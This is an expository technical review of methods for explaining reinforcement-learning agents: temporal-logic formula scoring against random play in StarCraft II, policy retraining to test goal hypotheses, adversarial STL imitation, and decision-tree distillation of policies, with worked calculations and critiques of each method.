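This is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no distributions whose probabilities of "yes" are p and q. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. If all formulas were equally probable beforehand, the one with the highest D is now the most probable.

D has the same value for a formula and its negation, so "the Command Center falls" and "the Command Center never falls" would tie. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues break the tie by assuming that the demonstrator is at least as good as random and setting the score to zero when p < q.

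In one group of games played by the hand-written expert, the Command Center fell 72% of the time, against 4% for the random agent. These rates give a score of 0.72 × ln 18 + 0.28 × ln(0.28/0.96) = 2.08 − 0.35, or about 1.74. Sequeira and colleagues report 1.83 because they used unrounded rates, and a random rate of 3.5% instead of 4% accounts for the difference.

| Statement | Agent's rate | Random agent's rate | Score from these rates |
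|---|---|---|---|
| The Command Center stands at the first step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| It falls (trained agent, all games) | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| It falls (expert, all games) | 0.52 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| It falls (expert, one group of games) | 0.72 | 0.04 | 1.74 |

The trivial formula CCPresent now scores exactly zero. The formula Winning, which a search for an exact fit would have discarded, scores about 0.07 per game for the trained agent. Although this score is small, it adds up to about 68 over 1,000 games, so the games are e^68 times as probable under this model as under random play. The score measures the size of the difference per game, and the number of games determines how sure one can be that the difference is real.

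### Assumptions behind the score

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare their model with an earlier method by Kasenberg and Scheutz, which also used an agent that acts at random. That method had to work through every combination of environment state and progress on the formula, which was slow even with two states and two actions. The new score was usable for StarCraft II because it needs only the two rates, and anyone who can record games can estimate both.

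The derivation assumes a finite environment with a fixed starting state, traces of equal length, and a demonstrator with a single formula in mind, but StarCraft II games differ in length and start from different maps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) later pointed out, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, that the maximum-entropy model also requires the environment to be deterministic or the agent to fix its actions in advance. Otherwise the model lets the agent's choices depend on events that have not happened yet. In their example, wind sometimes pushes an agent off course in a grid. The maximum-entropy model underestimates the chance of slipping, so it fails to predict that the agent will correct its path afterwards.

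Sequeira and colleagues describe the StarCraft II engine as close to deterministic, with some randomness in how individual units behave. But their agent reacts to events in the game and to a map that varies from game to game, so it is safer to treat D as a measure of how well a formula separates two sets of games than as the probability that the agent was pursuing that formula.

The 2019 version replaces maximum entropy with maximum causal entropy, in which each action depends only on what has happened so far. It can also use failures as evidence. The agent in the wind never reaches the yellow tile it is heading for, but an observer can still guess the goal. The causal model can likewise count the attempt as evidence for that goal, because it computes the probability of each action. The older score gives p = 0 for that single failed trace, which rules the goal out. The trained StarCraft II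 agent fails to destroy the Command Center in 87% of its games, so a method that counts only successes may miss much of what the agent attempts.

The newer model is harder to apply, however, because a direct calculation takes time exponential in the length of the episode. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia reduced this to polynomial time with binary decision diagrams, which store identical branches of a decision tree only once, but their method still needs the environment's transition probabilities. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al., 2021) extended the search to much larger classes of formulas and automata. It treats the planner that predicts the agent's behaviour as a black box, but was demonstrated with only a few predefined features. Neither method looks ready for a game like StarCraft II, where the transition probabilities are only implicit in the engine.

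### The score favours specific formulas

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if two formulas are true of the same games played by the agent, and one implies the other, the stronger formula scores at least as high. Both formulas have the same p, but random play satisfies the stronger one no more often than the weaker one, and D grows as q falls further below p. For example, if the agent attacks the Command Center every time it gets aircraft, then "it gets aircraft and attacks" scores at least as high as "it gets aircraft". The search for the shortest consistent formula tends to favor the weaker formula instead.

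This result also speeds up the search. In the only experiment, a robot started with the rules that it should reach a recharging tile and avoid lava. A person gave it five demonstrations of a further rule, that after stepping in water it must dry off before recharging. The program used the implications among the 930 candidate formulas, so it needed the random rate of only 172, and it found exactly the right rule in about 95 seconds. This is encouraging, but the experiment used one small grid with four features, and the candidate list contained the right rule.

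The same preference becomes a problem if formulas can be of any size. Neider and Gavran's formula that lists the differences between two sets of traces is true of every game the agent played and of no random game, so it would get the highest score. The score has no penalty for length, so the list of candidates has to exclude such formulas.

A rate of exactly zero is also a problem because it makes D infinite, so Sequeira and colleagues keep both rates between ε and 1 − ε for a very small ε. They don't state its value, but their highest printed score is 23.03, which is what perfect separation gives if ε is 10^−10. With ε this small, the ranking depends heavily on whether the random agent ever satisfied the formula.

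Two tactics from the same group of 224 expert games illustrate this. The expert satisfied the first in 44% of the games, and its score of 1.76 implies that the random agent did so in about four games out of 1,000. The expert satisfied the second in only 34%, but the random agent never did, and the score is 7.27. So about four random games affected the ranking more than 22 expert games did. Zero successes in 1,000 games is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would give the second tactic a score of about 1.3. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did not have this problem because they computed q exactly from a model of the grid. With sampled games, a larger ε, such as one over the number of random games, would probably give a more stable ranking.

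### Turning games into vectors

Sequeira and colleagues first divided each agent's games into clusters, hoping that each cluster would contain one way of solving the task, and then applied the score to each cluster separately. They used 900 of each agent's 1,000 games for clustering and kept the rest for evaluation.

Clustering requires a distance between games, but the games differ in length. The method therefore converts each trace into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the same for every game by that agent. The method treats features that describe the situation, such as which units are alive, differently from features that describe actions, such as advancing or attacking.

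The vector contains a discounted count for each situation feature. Each step at which the feature is true adds 0.99^t to the count, where t is the number of steps since the start of the game. A feature that is true for the first ten steps has a count of 9.6. If the same ten steps begin 100 steps into the game, the count is 3.5. The count distinguishes early events from late ones, but it doesn't record the order in which they happened.

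For actions, the order matters more. Sequeira and colleagues adapted a method from *Sequence Graph Transform (SGT)* (Ranjan, Ebrahimi and Paynabar, 2016) that measures how closely one symbol tends to follow another. For symbols u and v, it averages the weight e^(−κ × distance) over every pair of positions in which u comes before v. In Ranjan and colleagues' example, A occurs at positions 2, 3 and 6, and B at positions 5 and 8. A comes first in five pairs, at distances 3, 2, 6, 5 and 2, so the average weight is 0.066 when κ = 1. The average for "B, then A" uses different pairs, so the measure depends on which symbol comes first.

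The original method requires one symbol per position, but a StarCraft trace has many features at each step. Sequeira and colleagues extended the method to all pairs of feature values, including pairs in which a feature is false. They also tried the extended method on every feature, but found that plain counts for the situation features gave clearer groups with less computation.

The paper sets κ to 1 to capture long-term dependencies, but this value probably doesn't capture them. The weight is 0.37 at one step, 0.007 at five steps and 0.00005 at ten, while the trained agent's games last 214 steps on average. When two actions occur many times, the average mostly reflects neighbouring steps. The method later rescales each number to the range from 0 to 1, which can magnify small differences and may recover some long-range information. A smaller κ would have included this information more directly.

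Removing the numbers that never vary leaves 60 numbers for the situation and 4,119 for action patterns in the expert's games, and 60 and 5,305 in the trained agent's. Action patterns therefore make up about 99% of each vector and probably dominate the distances. Sequeira and colleagues also use the version of the transform that takes length into account, so two games with the same pattern but very different lengths end up far apart.

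### Grouping the games

The hierarchical clustering algorithm starts with every game in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. The distance between two games depends on the angle between their vectors. The distance between two clusters is the largest distance between a game in one and a game in the other, which favours compact clusters.

The procedure would eventually merge everything into one cluster, so something has to determine where to stop. Sequeira and colleagues use the Caliński-Harabasz score. For n games in k clusters, it is

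(B / (k − 1)) / (W / (n − k)),

where B measures how far the cluster centres lie from the overall centre, with larger clusters counting for more, and W measures how far the games lie from their own cluster's centre. A high value means compact clusters that are far apart. Sequeira and colleagues tried every k from 2 to 10, and the score was highest at four for both agents.

The expert's clusters contain 245, 224, 224 and 207 games, while the trained agent's contain 535, 158, 205 and 2. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the best k can indicate how many different strategies an agent uses, but they draw no conclusions from the cluster of two games. That leaves three usable clusters for the trained agent, one of which contains 59% of its games.

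The next step compares each cluster with all of the random agent's games, not with a matching subset. Map features can therefore score above zero if a cluster happens to contain many maps of one kind.

### Filling in the templates

For each cluster, the method searches for tactics. A tactic links an action either to the condition under which the agent takes it or to the goal it serves. Each kind has a template:

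- Condition-action: F(Condition AND X(G[0,d;r](Action)))
- Action-goal: F(U[1,1000;r](Action AND NOT Goal, Goal))

The first has the same form as the aircraft formula in the six-step example, except that the agent needs to perform the action for only a share r of the window, which covers d + 1 steps. The second is true if, from some point on, the agent performs the action for at least a share r of the steps until the goal becomes true. The limit of 1,000 has no effect because no game lasts that long.

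Sequeira and colleagues selected 25 situation features and 26 action features by hand. Each condition or goal is a situation feature or its negation, and each action is an action feature. There are 15 values of d, from 0 to 200, and four of r, from 0.7 to 1. The condition-action template thus has 50 × 26 × 15 × 4 = 78,000 versions, and the action-goal template, which doesn't use d, has 5,200. Three of the situation features have four possible values each, such as whether the agent's army is stronger, weaker, equal or impossible to compare. Splitting these into true-or-false features raises the totals to about 106,000 and 7,000.

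A program can score all of these. But if a condition could join two features with AND, there would be more than thirty times as many condition-action candidates. Pairing each condition-action formula with each action-goal formula would give about 750 million combinations. Sequeira and colleagues considered searching for whole strategies directly but found that there were too many combinations for this to be feasible.

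Templates would be useful even with unlimited computing power. They exclude long formulas that just list the agent's games, which would otherwise score better. They also ensure that every result can be put in plain words, such as "once it has aircraft, it attacks". But the method can't find behaviour that doesn't fit a template. For example, neither template can express that the agent never enters a certain area, or that it alternates between two targets.

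Formulas built with F and AND suit the score better than formulas of the form "whenever the condition holds, the agent acts". The random agent gets aircraft in only about 5% of its games, and the rule "whenever the agent has aircraft, it attacks" holds automatically in the rest. Even an agent that always follows the rule could therefore score no more than ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05. Random play rarely satisfies the version with F and AND, so an agent that consistently satisfies it can score highly.

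The action-goal template doesn't test how long the agent performs the action, because F allows the "until" to begin at any step, including the last one before the goal comes true. With r = 1, the formula is true exactly when the agent performs the action at some step where the goal is false and the goal is true at the next step. A lower r makes the formula easier to satisfy. A high score for "it attacks the Command Center until the Command Center falls" therefore shows that the agent was attacking at the end, not how long the attack lasted. The condition-action template does test duration if d is large.

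### From tactics to a strategy

Sequeira and colleagues reserve the word "strategy" for the overall aim of the agent's play, and describe it by combining tactics. Two tactics are linked when the same feature is the goal of one action and the condition for another. For example, if the agent attacks until it has aircraft, then sends the aircraft to attack, the feature "has aircraft" links the two tactics into a two-stage plan.

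To find such links in a cluster, the method ranks the situation features by their own scores and keeps the top three. For each feature, it reports the highest-scoring action-goal tactic with that feature as the goal and the highest-scoring condition-action tactic with it as the condition. Some features have only one of these tactics. The fall of the Command Center ends the game, so it can be a goal but not a condition for further action. The presence of a particular building at the start can't be a goal, because the agent can't control it.

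The method scores each tactic separately and never tests them in combination. In one cluster of the trained agent's games, 99% satisfy the tactic that leads to aircraft, but only 39% satisfy the one that continues from there. At most 39% of these games can therefore follow the combined plan as stated, even though each tactic separates the agent well from random play. It would be easy to evaluate the combined formula on the same traces to find its satisfaction rate.

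### Whole games or parts of games

Sequeira and colleagues themselves doubt whether clusters of whole games are the right units. Clustering is based on patterns that are frequent over an entire game, while tactics are short sequences that lead to a goal. Two games may be similar for 200 steps but differ in the one decision that matters, and two games in which the agent follows the same plan may end up in different clusters because one lasted much longer.

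They propose two remedies. The first, which they had begun to explore, is to skip the clustering, search for tactics in all games together, and combine these tactics into larger strategies. This avoids a bad partition, but it makes tactics that suit only some maps harder to find. For example, the expert destroys the Command Center in every game of one cluster, which gives that event a score of 3.35 there but only about 1.0 over all the expert's games.

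The second remedy is to cut each game at key decision points and apply the method to the segments. A strategy would then be a path through these points, such as taking the Starport first or going straight for the Command Center. But Sequeira and colleagues note that the random agent may never reach the same points. It has aircraft in only 5% of its 1,000 games, so it would supply about 50 segments to compare with what the trained agent does once it has aircraft. One solution would be to start the random agent from positions the trained agent has reached, if the simulator can restart from them.

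No later paper appears to have adopted either remedy. The closest is *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which splits recorded runs of a policy into segments and matches the segments to parts of a task, so that training can concentrate on the subtask where the agent is stuck. But the researchers write down the task and its parts in advance. For an agent whose strategy is unknown, a method would have to find the decision points and the formulas at the same time.

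## The goal formula whose trained policy acts like the agent

A score that depends on a second set of games, such as games played by a random agent, changes when that second set changes. *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023) raises this objection to all methods that look for the formula that best separates two sets of traces. Methods that use only the agent's own traces still depend on what happened to occur in those games. Yuasa and colleagues instead assume that the researcher has the policy itself.

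A policy contains information that its traces lack. Suppose a StarCraft agent that has aircraft attacks the Command Center. The trace records the attack but not whether the agent chose it with probability 0.99 or with probability 0.3 from several options it rated about equally. In the first case the attack probably matters for the agent's goal, and in the second it may be incidental. To estimate these probabilities from traces, a researcher would need many games that pass through the same situation, but situations rarely repeat in a large game. The policy also gives probabilities for situations that the recorded games never reached.

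On this view, a formula explains an agent if a policy trained to satisfy the formula would choose the same actions as the agent. The formula is a hypothesis about the agent's goal, and it is tested by comparing the behaviour that goal would produce with what the agent does. People can check a claim that a driver is heading for the airport in a similar way, by asking whether someone going there would have taken the same turns.

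### Formulas as strings of bits

Yuasa and colleagues consider only explanations of the form F(task) AND G(constraints), because they assume the agent tries to achieve something while always respecting certain limits. The task and the constraints are built from predicates, which are true-or-false conditions such as "the distance to the goal is below 1". Each part has at most two clauses and is either an AND of ORs or an OR of ANDs.

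With N predicates, a string of 3N + 2 bits describes such a formula. The first N bits record which predicates are negated. The next N assign each predicate to the task or the constraints, and another N assign it to the first or second clause of that part. The last two bits give the form of the task and of the constraints.

In a car-parking problem with the predicates "at the goal", "near the other car" and "near a wall", the string 011 011 001 00 stands for

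F(goal) AND G(NOT car AND NOT wall).

Two formulas are neighbours if their strings differ in one bit, but that bit can change the meaning a great deal. Flipping the ninth bit puts both constraints in the same clause and gives G(NOT car OR NOT wall), which only forbids being near both at once. Flipping the fifth bit moves the other car into the task and gives F(goal OR NOT car) AND G(NOT wall).

### From a formula to a trained policy

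A program first converts the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress towards satisfying it. For the parking formula, the automaton stays in its starting state until the car reaches the goal without being near the other car or a wall, and then moves to an accepting state. If the car comes too close to either, the automaton moves to a trap state, from which the formula can no longer be satisfied.

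The automaton supplies the reward for training. When its state changes, the agent receives the robustness of the condition that caused the change, negated if the new state is a trap. When the state stays the same, the agent receives nothing. This reward gives little guidance to an agent that has to find the goal by chance, so Yuasa and colleagues used a denser version for parking. In this version, while the state stays the same, the agent receives β times the robustness of whichever condition for moving to a non-trap state is closest to being true. If β were 0.1 and the distance to the goal were the weakest part of that condition, a car 6 units away would receive 0.1 × (1 − 6) = −0.5 per step, and one 2 units away would receive −0.1.

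Several policies can satisfy a formula equally well, so the method trains more than one for each formula and keeps the one with the highest entropy (the most even action probabilities). This policy is the least biased toward actions the formula does not require. The paper's text describes this rule, but its pseudocode keeps the policy that best matches the agent. The method also discards any formula whose policy earns an average return below 0.05, which removes goals that are impossible in the environment.

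### Comparing the choices

The next step compares the trained policy π_φ with the agent's policy π_tar, called the target policy, on randomly sampled states in which the formula can still come true. In each state s, the method computes the KL divergence between the two sets of action probabilities:

D(s) = Σ_a π_φ(a | s) ln(π_φ(a | s) / π_tar(a | s)).

A low KL divergence is good here because it means the trained policy and the agent's policy choose actions similarly, whereas Sequeira and colleagues looked for a high divergence from random play.

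The score of a formula is U = −Σ_i w_i D(s_i). The weights w_i add up to 1 and are proportional to the agent's certainty in each state,

c(s) = 1 − H(s) / H_max,

where H(s) = −Σ_a π_tar(a | s) ln π_tar(a | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice and H_max is its largest possible value. An agent that always takes the same action in a state has certainty 1 there, and an agent that chooses evenly has certainty 0.

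An invented example with two actions and three states illustrates the effect. The second and third columns give the probability of the first action.

| State | Agent | Trained policy | D(s) | Certainty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted divergence is about 0.28, compared with a plain average of 0.43. The policies disagree most in state 3, but that disagreement doesn't affect the score.

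Yuasa and colleagues suggest that an agent's lack of preference in some states could help decide between explanations, but their weights exclude those states. If a policy trained on a formula strongly prefers one action where the agent is indifferent, that should count against the formula. Excluding these states does have a practical justification, because a policy's choices among equally good actions are partly accidents of training.

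### Catch-all formulas

If researchers scored formulas only by how many of the agent's traces satisfy them, F(AirPresent OR TargetCC OR CCPresent) would get a perfect score in StarCraft, and so would CCPresent alone. Yuasa and colleagues call such formulas "catch-all" explanations. Almost any behaviour satisfies them, often because they join many predicates with OR.

Retraining should reveal formulas that any policy satisfies at the first step. Training on such a formula does not favor any action over another, so the policy should keep choosing actions fairly evenly. Because a competent agent does not choose evenly, the divergence between the two policies should be large.

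Comparing the agent with random play also eliminates catch-all formulas, but retraining has a clearer advantage when a formula describes a by-product of the agent's strategy. Suppose an agent captures the Starport only because its defenders block the way to the Command Center. A random agent rarely gets aircraft, so "eventually it has aircraft" separates the two agents well. But a policy trained only to get aircraft would get no reward for attacking the Command Center afterwards, and comparing its choices with the agent's would reveal the difference.

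### The search and its results

The search starts from a random formula, trains policies for all its neighbours, and moves to the best neighbour if it improves the score. If none does, an expansion step tries the neighbours with their last two bits flipped. If that fails, an extension step tries the neighbours of up to three of the best neighbours, even though those three score worse than the current formula. The procedure runs from several random starts, and the best formula found is the explanation.

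Yuasa and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments:

- In capture the flag, a blue and a red agent move on a grid. When they meet, the one on its own territory kills the other with probability 75%. The red agent follows a fixed rule for defending its border, and the method has to explain the blue one.
- In parking, a car has to reach a marked spot without hitting the walls or another car. States and actions are continuous.
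- In robot navigation, a robot has to reach a goal in an area with hazards and a vase.

In each environment they trained a target policy on a known formula, so they could check whether the search recovered it.

| Environment | Target formula | Possible formulas | Starts that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | F(blue at red flag AND NOT red at blue flag) AND G(NOT near red OR in blue territory) | 640 | 2 of 10 |
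| Parking | F(goal) AND G(NOT car AND NOT wall) | 96 | 3 of 8 |
| Robot navigation | F(goal) AND G(NOT hazard AND NOT vase) | 96 | 6 of 8 |

The true formula had the best score in every environment, so one successful start is enough, even when the success rate for single starts is low. At a rate of 2 in 10, ten starts would include at least one success about 89% of the time. Without the expansion step, the extension step or the state weights, the search did not find the target.

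However, the local search saved little or no work. In robot navigation, it examined between 22% and 30% of the formulas from each start, which adds up to about 205% over the eight starts. Unless the starts shared results, training policies for all 96 formulas would have taken about half as much work and could not have missed the right one. In capture the flag, the search examined about 530 formulas in total over ten starts, out of 640 possible formulas. With three training runs per formula, that is nearly 1,600 runs to explain one agent on a small grid. Yuasa and colleagues give no running times and don't compare the method with any other, so the experiments don't show whether the policy's probabilities lead to better explanations than traces do.

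The test also favoured the method, because the target policies came from the same training procedure as the candidates, with a reward derived from a formula in the search space. In parking and robot navigation, the true formula has a divergence of 0.00, while another candidate formula in parking has 7.35 × 10^−4. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to agree so exactly, so the candidate's training probably repeated the target's.

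In capture the flag, the divergences range from 8.00 × 10^−8 for the true formula to 8.52 × 10^−5 for the worst of the ten results. If these are averages as defined above, Pinsker's inequality implies that even the worst formula's policy gave any action a probability within about 0.7 percentage points of the agent's, on average. But that formula requires the blue agent to stay in its own territory except when it is at the red flag, which is a very different way to play, so the printed values may contain a scaling factor that the definition omits. In that case, they would still rank the formulas but would not show how closely the best policy matches the agent.

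The ranking is informative at the top but unreliable just below it. The formula with the second-lowest divergence, 1.46 × 10^−7, has only leaving the blue territory as its task. A formula much closer in meaning to the target, whose task is to capture the red flag, has a divergence about five times as large.

### An agent not trained on a formula

The most realistic test used a second robot policy, which Yuasa and colleagues trained on an ordinary reward instead of a formula. It reached the goal about 60% of the time, and it sometimes hit the vase because nothing penalised it for doing so. The best explanation was

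F(goal OR NOT vase) AND G(NOT hazard).

Yuasa and colleagues consider this explanation reasonable, given how the robot behaved. The constraint is right, since the policy had learned to avoid hazards. But a robot that does not start at the vase satisfies the task, F(goal OR NOT vase), at the first step, whatever it does afterward. The vase appears in the task partly because the string of bits cannot leave a predicate out of the formula.

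More worryingly, the candidate formulas' scores were almost identical. The formula's divergence was 3.0501 × 10^−4. Several other starts ended at F(NOT goal) AND G(NOT hazard OR NOT vase), which means that the robot is at some point not at the goal and never touches a hazard and the vase together. Almost any behaviour satisfies this, yet its divergence was only about 0.01% higher, at 3.0504 × 10^−4. A third formula, which allows the robot to enter a hazard but forbids it to touch the vase, scored 3.0508 × 10^−4. None of the trained policies was much closer to the agent than the others, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily have changed their order. The argument that retraining exposes catch-all formulas holds when some candidate fits the agent well, but here none did.

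### Limits of the argument

The method assumes that the agent's policy is close to the best one for some goal, which Yuasa and colleagues list as a limitation. Many agents do not fit this assumption. The trained StarCraft II agent, for example, usually fails to destroy the Command Center. A policy that had properly learned to destroy it would make different choices, so the correct goal might score badly. A researcher could try to reproduce the agent's failures by training the candidates with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice, but then a match would depend on the training as well as the goal.

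Even for a skilled agent, comparing policies can mislead in two ways. First, different goals may lead to the same choices. *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026), which describes a later method that went back to contrasting traces with random ones, gives an example from capture the flag. When the red agent heads straight for the blue flag, removing the reward for killing it should not change the best policy, because the blue agent has to kill it anyway to win. Only a different situation, such as a red agent that stays at home, could distinguish the two goals. Second, one goal may allow different choices. If the goal is to reach A or B, an agent that always goes to A and a trained policy that always goes to B will disagree in many states, even though the formula is right. Training several policies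 makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

Formulas of this fixed shape cannot express much of what a strategy contains. F(task) refers to a single moment, so no formula in the class can express "capture the Starport, and later destroy the Command Center". Every formula also mentions every predicate, so an explanation with the 51 features of Sequeira and colleagues would be unreadable. The string encoding it would have 155 bits, and each step of the search could require training new StarCraft II policies for 155 neighbours.

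The method also needs the agent's policy and a simulator for training other policies. A developer checking an agent before release has both, but someone with only recorded games has neither. PriTL, a tool by Roy and colleagues, also works from policies, but it calculates how often each one satisfies a formula and does no training.

### Testing a formula by imitation

Researchers who have only recordings can still test a formula by the behaviour it produces. *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for imitation learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The formulas are in signal temporal logic, whose conditions compare numbers with thresholds. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2024), describes the method and two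 tests in detail.

The method alternates between training two networks. One represents a formula and estimates its robustness on a trace. The other is a policy that learns to maximise this robustness. After each round, the method adds the policy's traces to the data as negative examples, and the first network has to find a formula that is true of the expert's traces but false of the policy's. The process stops when no formula separates them perfectly. If there are no negative examples at the start, a policy with random weights provides the first ones. The negative examples therefore start close to the random play of Sequeira and colleagues and become harder and harder to tell from the expert's behaviour.

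A driving test shows the benefit. A car cannot see a crosswalk because of fog and a second car in the next lane, so it should stop when the second car stops. Half of the 800 traces in the data showed wrong behaviour, such as failing to slow down for a pedestrian. After the first round, the policy drove so fast that it stopped far ahead of the other car. None of the original negative examples covered this mistake, but once the policy had made it, the method learned a formula that also limited the car's speed between steps 24 and 46.

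In the other test, a robot's 300 demonstrations went to region A or region B, then to region C, and always avoided an obstacle. After four rounds the formula was

(F[2,14](d_A < 1.5) OR F[4,12](d_B < 0.86)) AND F[12,20](d_C < 0.69),

where d_A, d_B and d_C are the distances to the centres of the regions. It describes the route correctly but leaves out the obstacle. Liu and colleagues explain that the formula could classify the data without it, and that their training favours simple formulas. The final policy avoided the obstacle anyway, so its traces gave the method no reason to add the missing rule. On a different map, a new policy trained on the same formula could drive straight into an obstacle.

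The final policy also went to B from every starting position, while the expert used both regions. A formula evaluated on one trace at a time cannot detect this difference, because each trip to B is acceptable by itself. Yuasa and colleagues' comparison of action probabilities would detect it, but would give the formula a lower score because of it, even though the formula is correct about the regions.

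## Rules and programs distilled from the policy itself

A temporal formula doesn't specify most of an agent's moves. "Go to A or B, then to C" correctly described the robot in Liu and colleagues' test, but it doesn't determine which way the robot turns at a given moment. On the fourth view, a description should specify every move. Researchers query the policy in many states and use its outputs to build a set of if-then rules, a short program, or another substitute that can play the game in the agent's place.

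The case for distilling a policy into rules or a program is strong. The resulting substitute gives an action for every state, including states that never came up in a recorded game. It needs no random agent for comparison and no temporal template. Anyone with the policy can also check the substitute against it move by move. The usual measure is fidelity, the share of states in which the two choose the same action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, tests fidelity on 20,000 states not used to fit the substitute.

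When a policy is stochastic, the "chosen" action usually means the most probable one. If an agent takes its most probable action 60% of the time, a substitute that always picks that action has perfect fidelity by this measure but predicts only 60% of the agent's moves.

### Fitting a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. To fit one, a program starts with a list of states, each labelled with the network's action. It tries every available question, such as "is the ball above the paddle?", and splits the list using the one whose answers best separate the actions. It then repeats this on each part until the states in a part share an action or the tree reaches a depth limit.

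A tree fitted to states from the network's own games can fail badly. If it copies the network in 99% of states, it gets through a game of 200 steps without a mistake only about 13% of the time. After a mistake, it may be in a position that the network would never have reached, where the training data has no example of what to do, so it makes more mistakes.

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore collected states from the tree's own play, as an older algorithm called DAgger does. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

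1. The network plays some games, and a program records its action in each state.
2. The program fits a tree to this list.
3. The tree plays, and the network labels every state that the tree reaches with the action it would have taken there.
4. The program adds these states to the list, fits a new tree to a sample from the whole list, and returns to step 3.
5. After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the best tree.

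VIPER's sample favours states in which mistakes are expensive. It draws each state s in proportion to

V(s) − min_a Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onward, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. The difference is the cost of the worst possible move. In Pong it should be large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when the ball is flying away.

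For Atari Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes and a perfect score of 21. A VIPER tree about one-sixth the size, with 127 nodes, scored 20. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to score 21. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees are not the best available compromise between size and performance.

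### Agreement and playing strength

Bastani and colleagues weighted the states because they wanted trees that play well and are easy to verify, which is a different aim from describing the network. One of their examples illustrates the difference. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a large reward at an exit near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. A substitute that always walks left agrees with this policy everywhere except at the exit, which it walks past, so it earns nothing. A substitute that always walks right disagrees with the policy almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

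Bastani and colleagues conclude from this that plain agreement is the wrong target. I think it shows the opposite for someone who wants to know what the agent does, because "it walks left" is a good description with one error, while "it walks right" is false.

In real games, too, a substitute that matches its network's moves more often does not necessarily play better. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) compares simple substitutes for networks that play Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, one substitute matched its network in 82.9% of moves but played poorly. In Road Runner, a decision tree matched its network in only 54.7% of moves but played better than the network.

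A general bound limits how much reward a substitute can lose, but it is weak. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves a version for rule lists. Suppose each step's reward lies between −R and R, future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, and the substitute disagrees with the network in a share ε of states, weighted by how often the network visits them. The loss is then at most 2Rε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, the bound is 200R, the largest possible difference between any two policies, so 99% fidelity guarantees nothing about playing strength.

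In a small environment, a program can calculate how much each disagreement lowers performance. On a task with a key, a door and 16,944 reachable states, this tightened Garrido-Merchán's bound by a median factor of about 13,700. But like PriTL, the calculation needs the environment's transition probabilities, so it can't be used for StarCraft II.

### From a branch to a rule

Each branch of a tree is a rule. In the StarCraft II combat task, a tree might ask whether the agent has aircraft (no), whether the Command Center is defended (yes), whether there is a Starport (yes), and whether the agent's force is stronger than the Starport's defenders (yes). If the branch ends in an attack on the Starport, the rule is

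IF NOT AirPresent AND CCDefended AND StarportPresent AND StrongerThanStarport THEN attack the Starport.

Every state follows exactly one branch, so this rule holds whatever the rest of the tree contains. Unlike a single rule from Sequeira and colleagues' hand-written expert, it can go directly inside the "always" operator, and the resulting formula holds for every game the tree plays.

A tree can need 25 leaves to express the expert's six rules if it tests their conditions in the same order, because it has to repeat the later rules. Everything after a rule with two conditions has to appear twice, once for states that fail the first condition and once for states that fail only the second.

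### Tactics from 43 board games

*Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2023) is the widest test of such trees in games. It extracts basic tactics, intended to help beginners, from policies trained by self-play. Instead of using a neural network, each policy adds up weights for local patterns around a possible move, such as "this move completes or breaks a line of five black pieces", and turns the totals into probabilities. Training starts with 72 to 452 simple patterns, depending on the game, and combines them into up to 400 more. Many of the patterns overlap, so a single weight is hard to interpret on its own.

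A tree with one output for every possible move would be unreadable in a game like chess, which has thousands. Soemers and colleagues' trees instead judge one move at a time. Their questions concern the patterns around the move, and their answer is a rating, which comes in three forms:

- The logit tree gives the same kind of raw score as the original policy.
- The multiclass tree estimates whether the move is among the best quarter, the middle half or the worst quarter.
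- The best-action tree estimates the move's probability as a share of the best move's probability.

Two variants of the best-action tree are chains of if-then-else rules, so a reader can forget each question once the answer is no. A chain of depth five uses at most five patterns, compared with at most 31 for a tree of the same depth.

Soemers and colleagues ran tournaments in 13 small games and 30 larger ones, including chess, Go and Hex. The logit trees generally played close to the level of the full policies, even with far fewer patterns. Strength tended to fall as the ratings became simpler, and the chains were weakest. Strength also depended heavily on how the original policy was trained. One training objective concentrates the weights on fewer patterns, and in the larger games some one-question trees from policies trained with it played about as well as depth-ten trees from policies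 trained to imitate a search algorithm.

Small trees were also useful as guides for search. Across the 30 larger games, search guided by the full policy beat plain search in 58% of matches on average. Search guided by logit trees averaged 70% at depth three and 59% at depth ten. Smaller trees take less time to evaluate, which leaves more time for search. The median was 69% for both the depth-three trees and the full policy, so the higher average probably came from games in which the full policy did badly.

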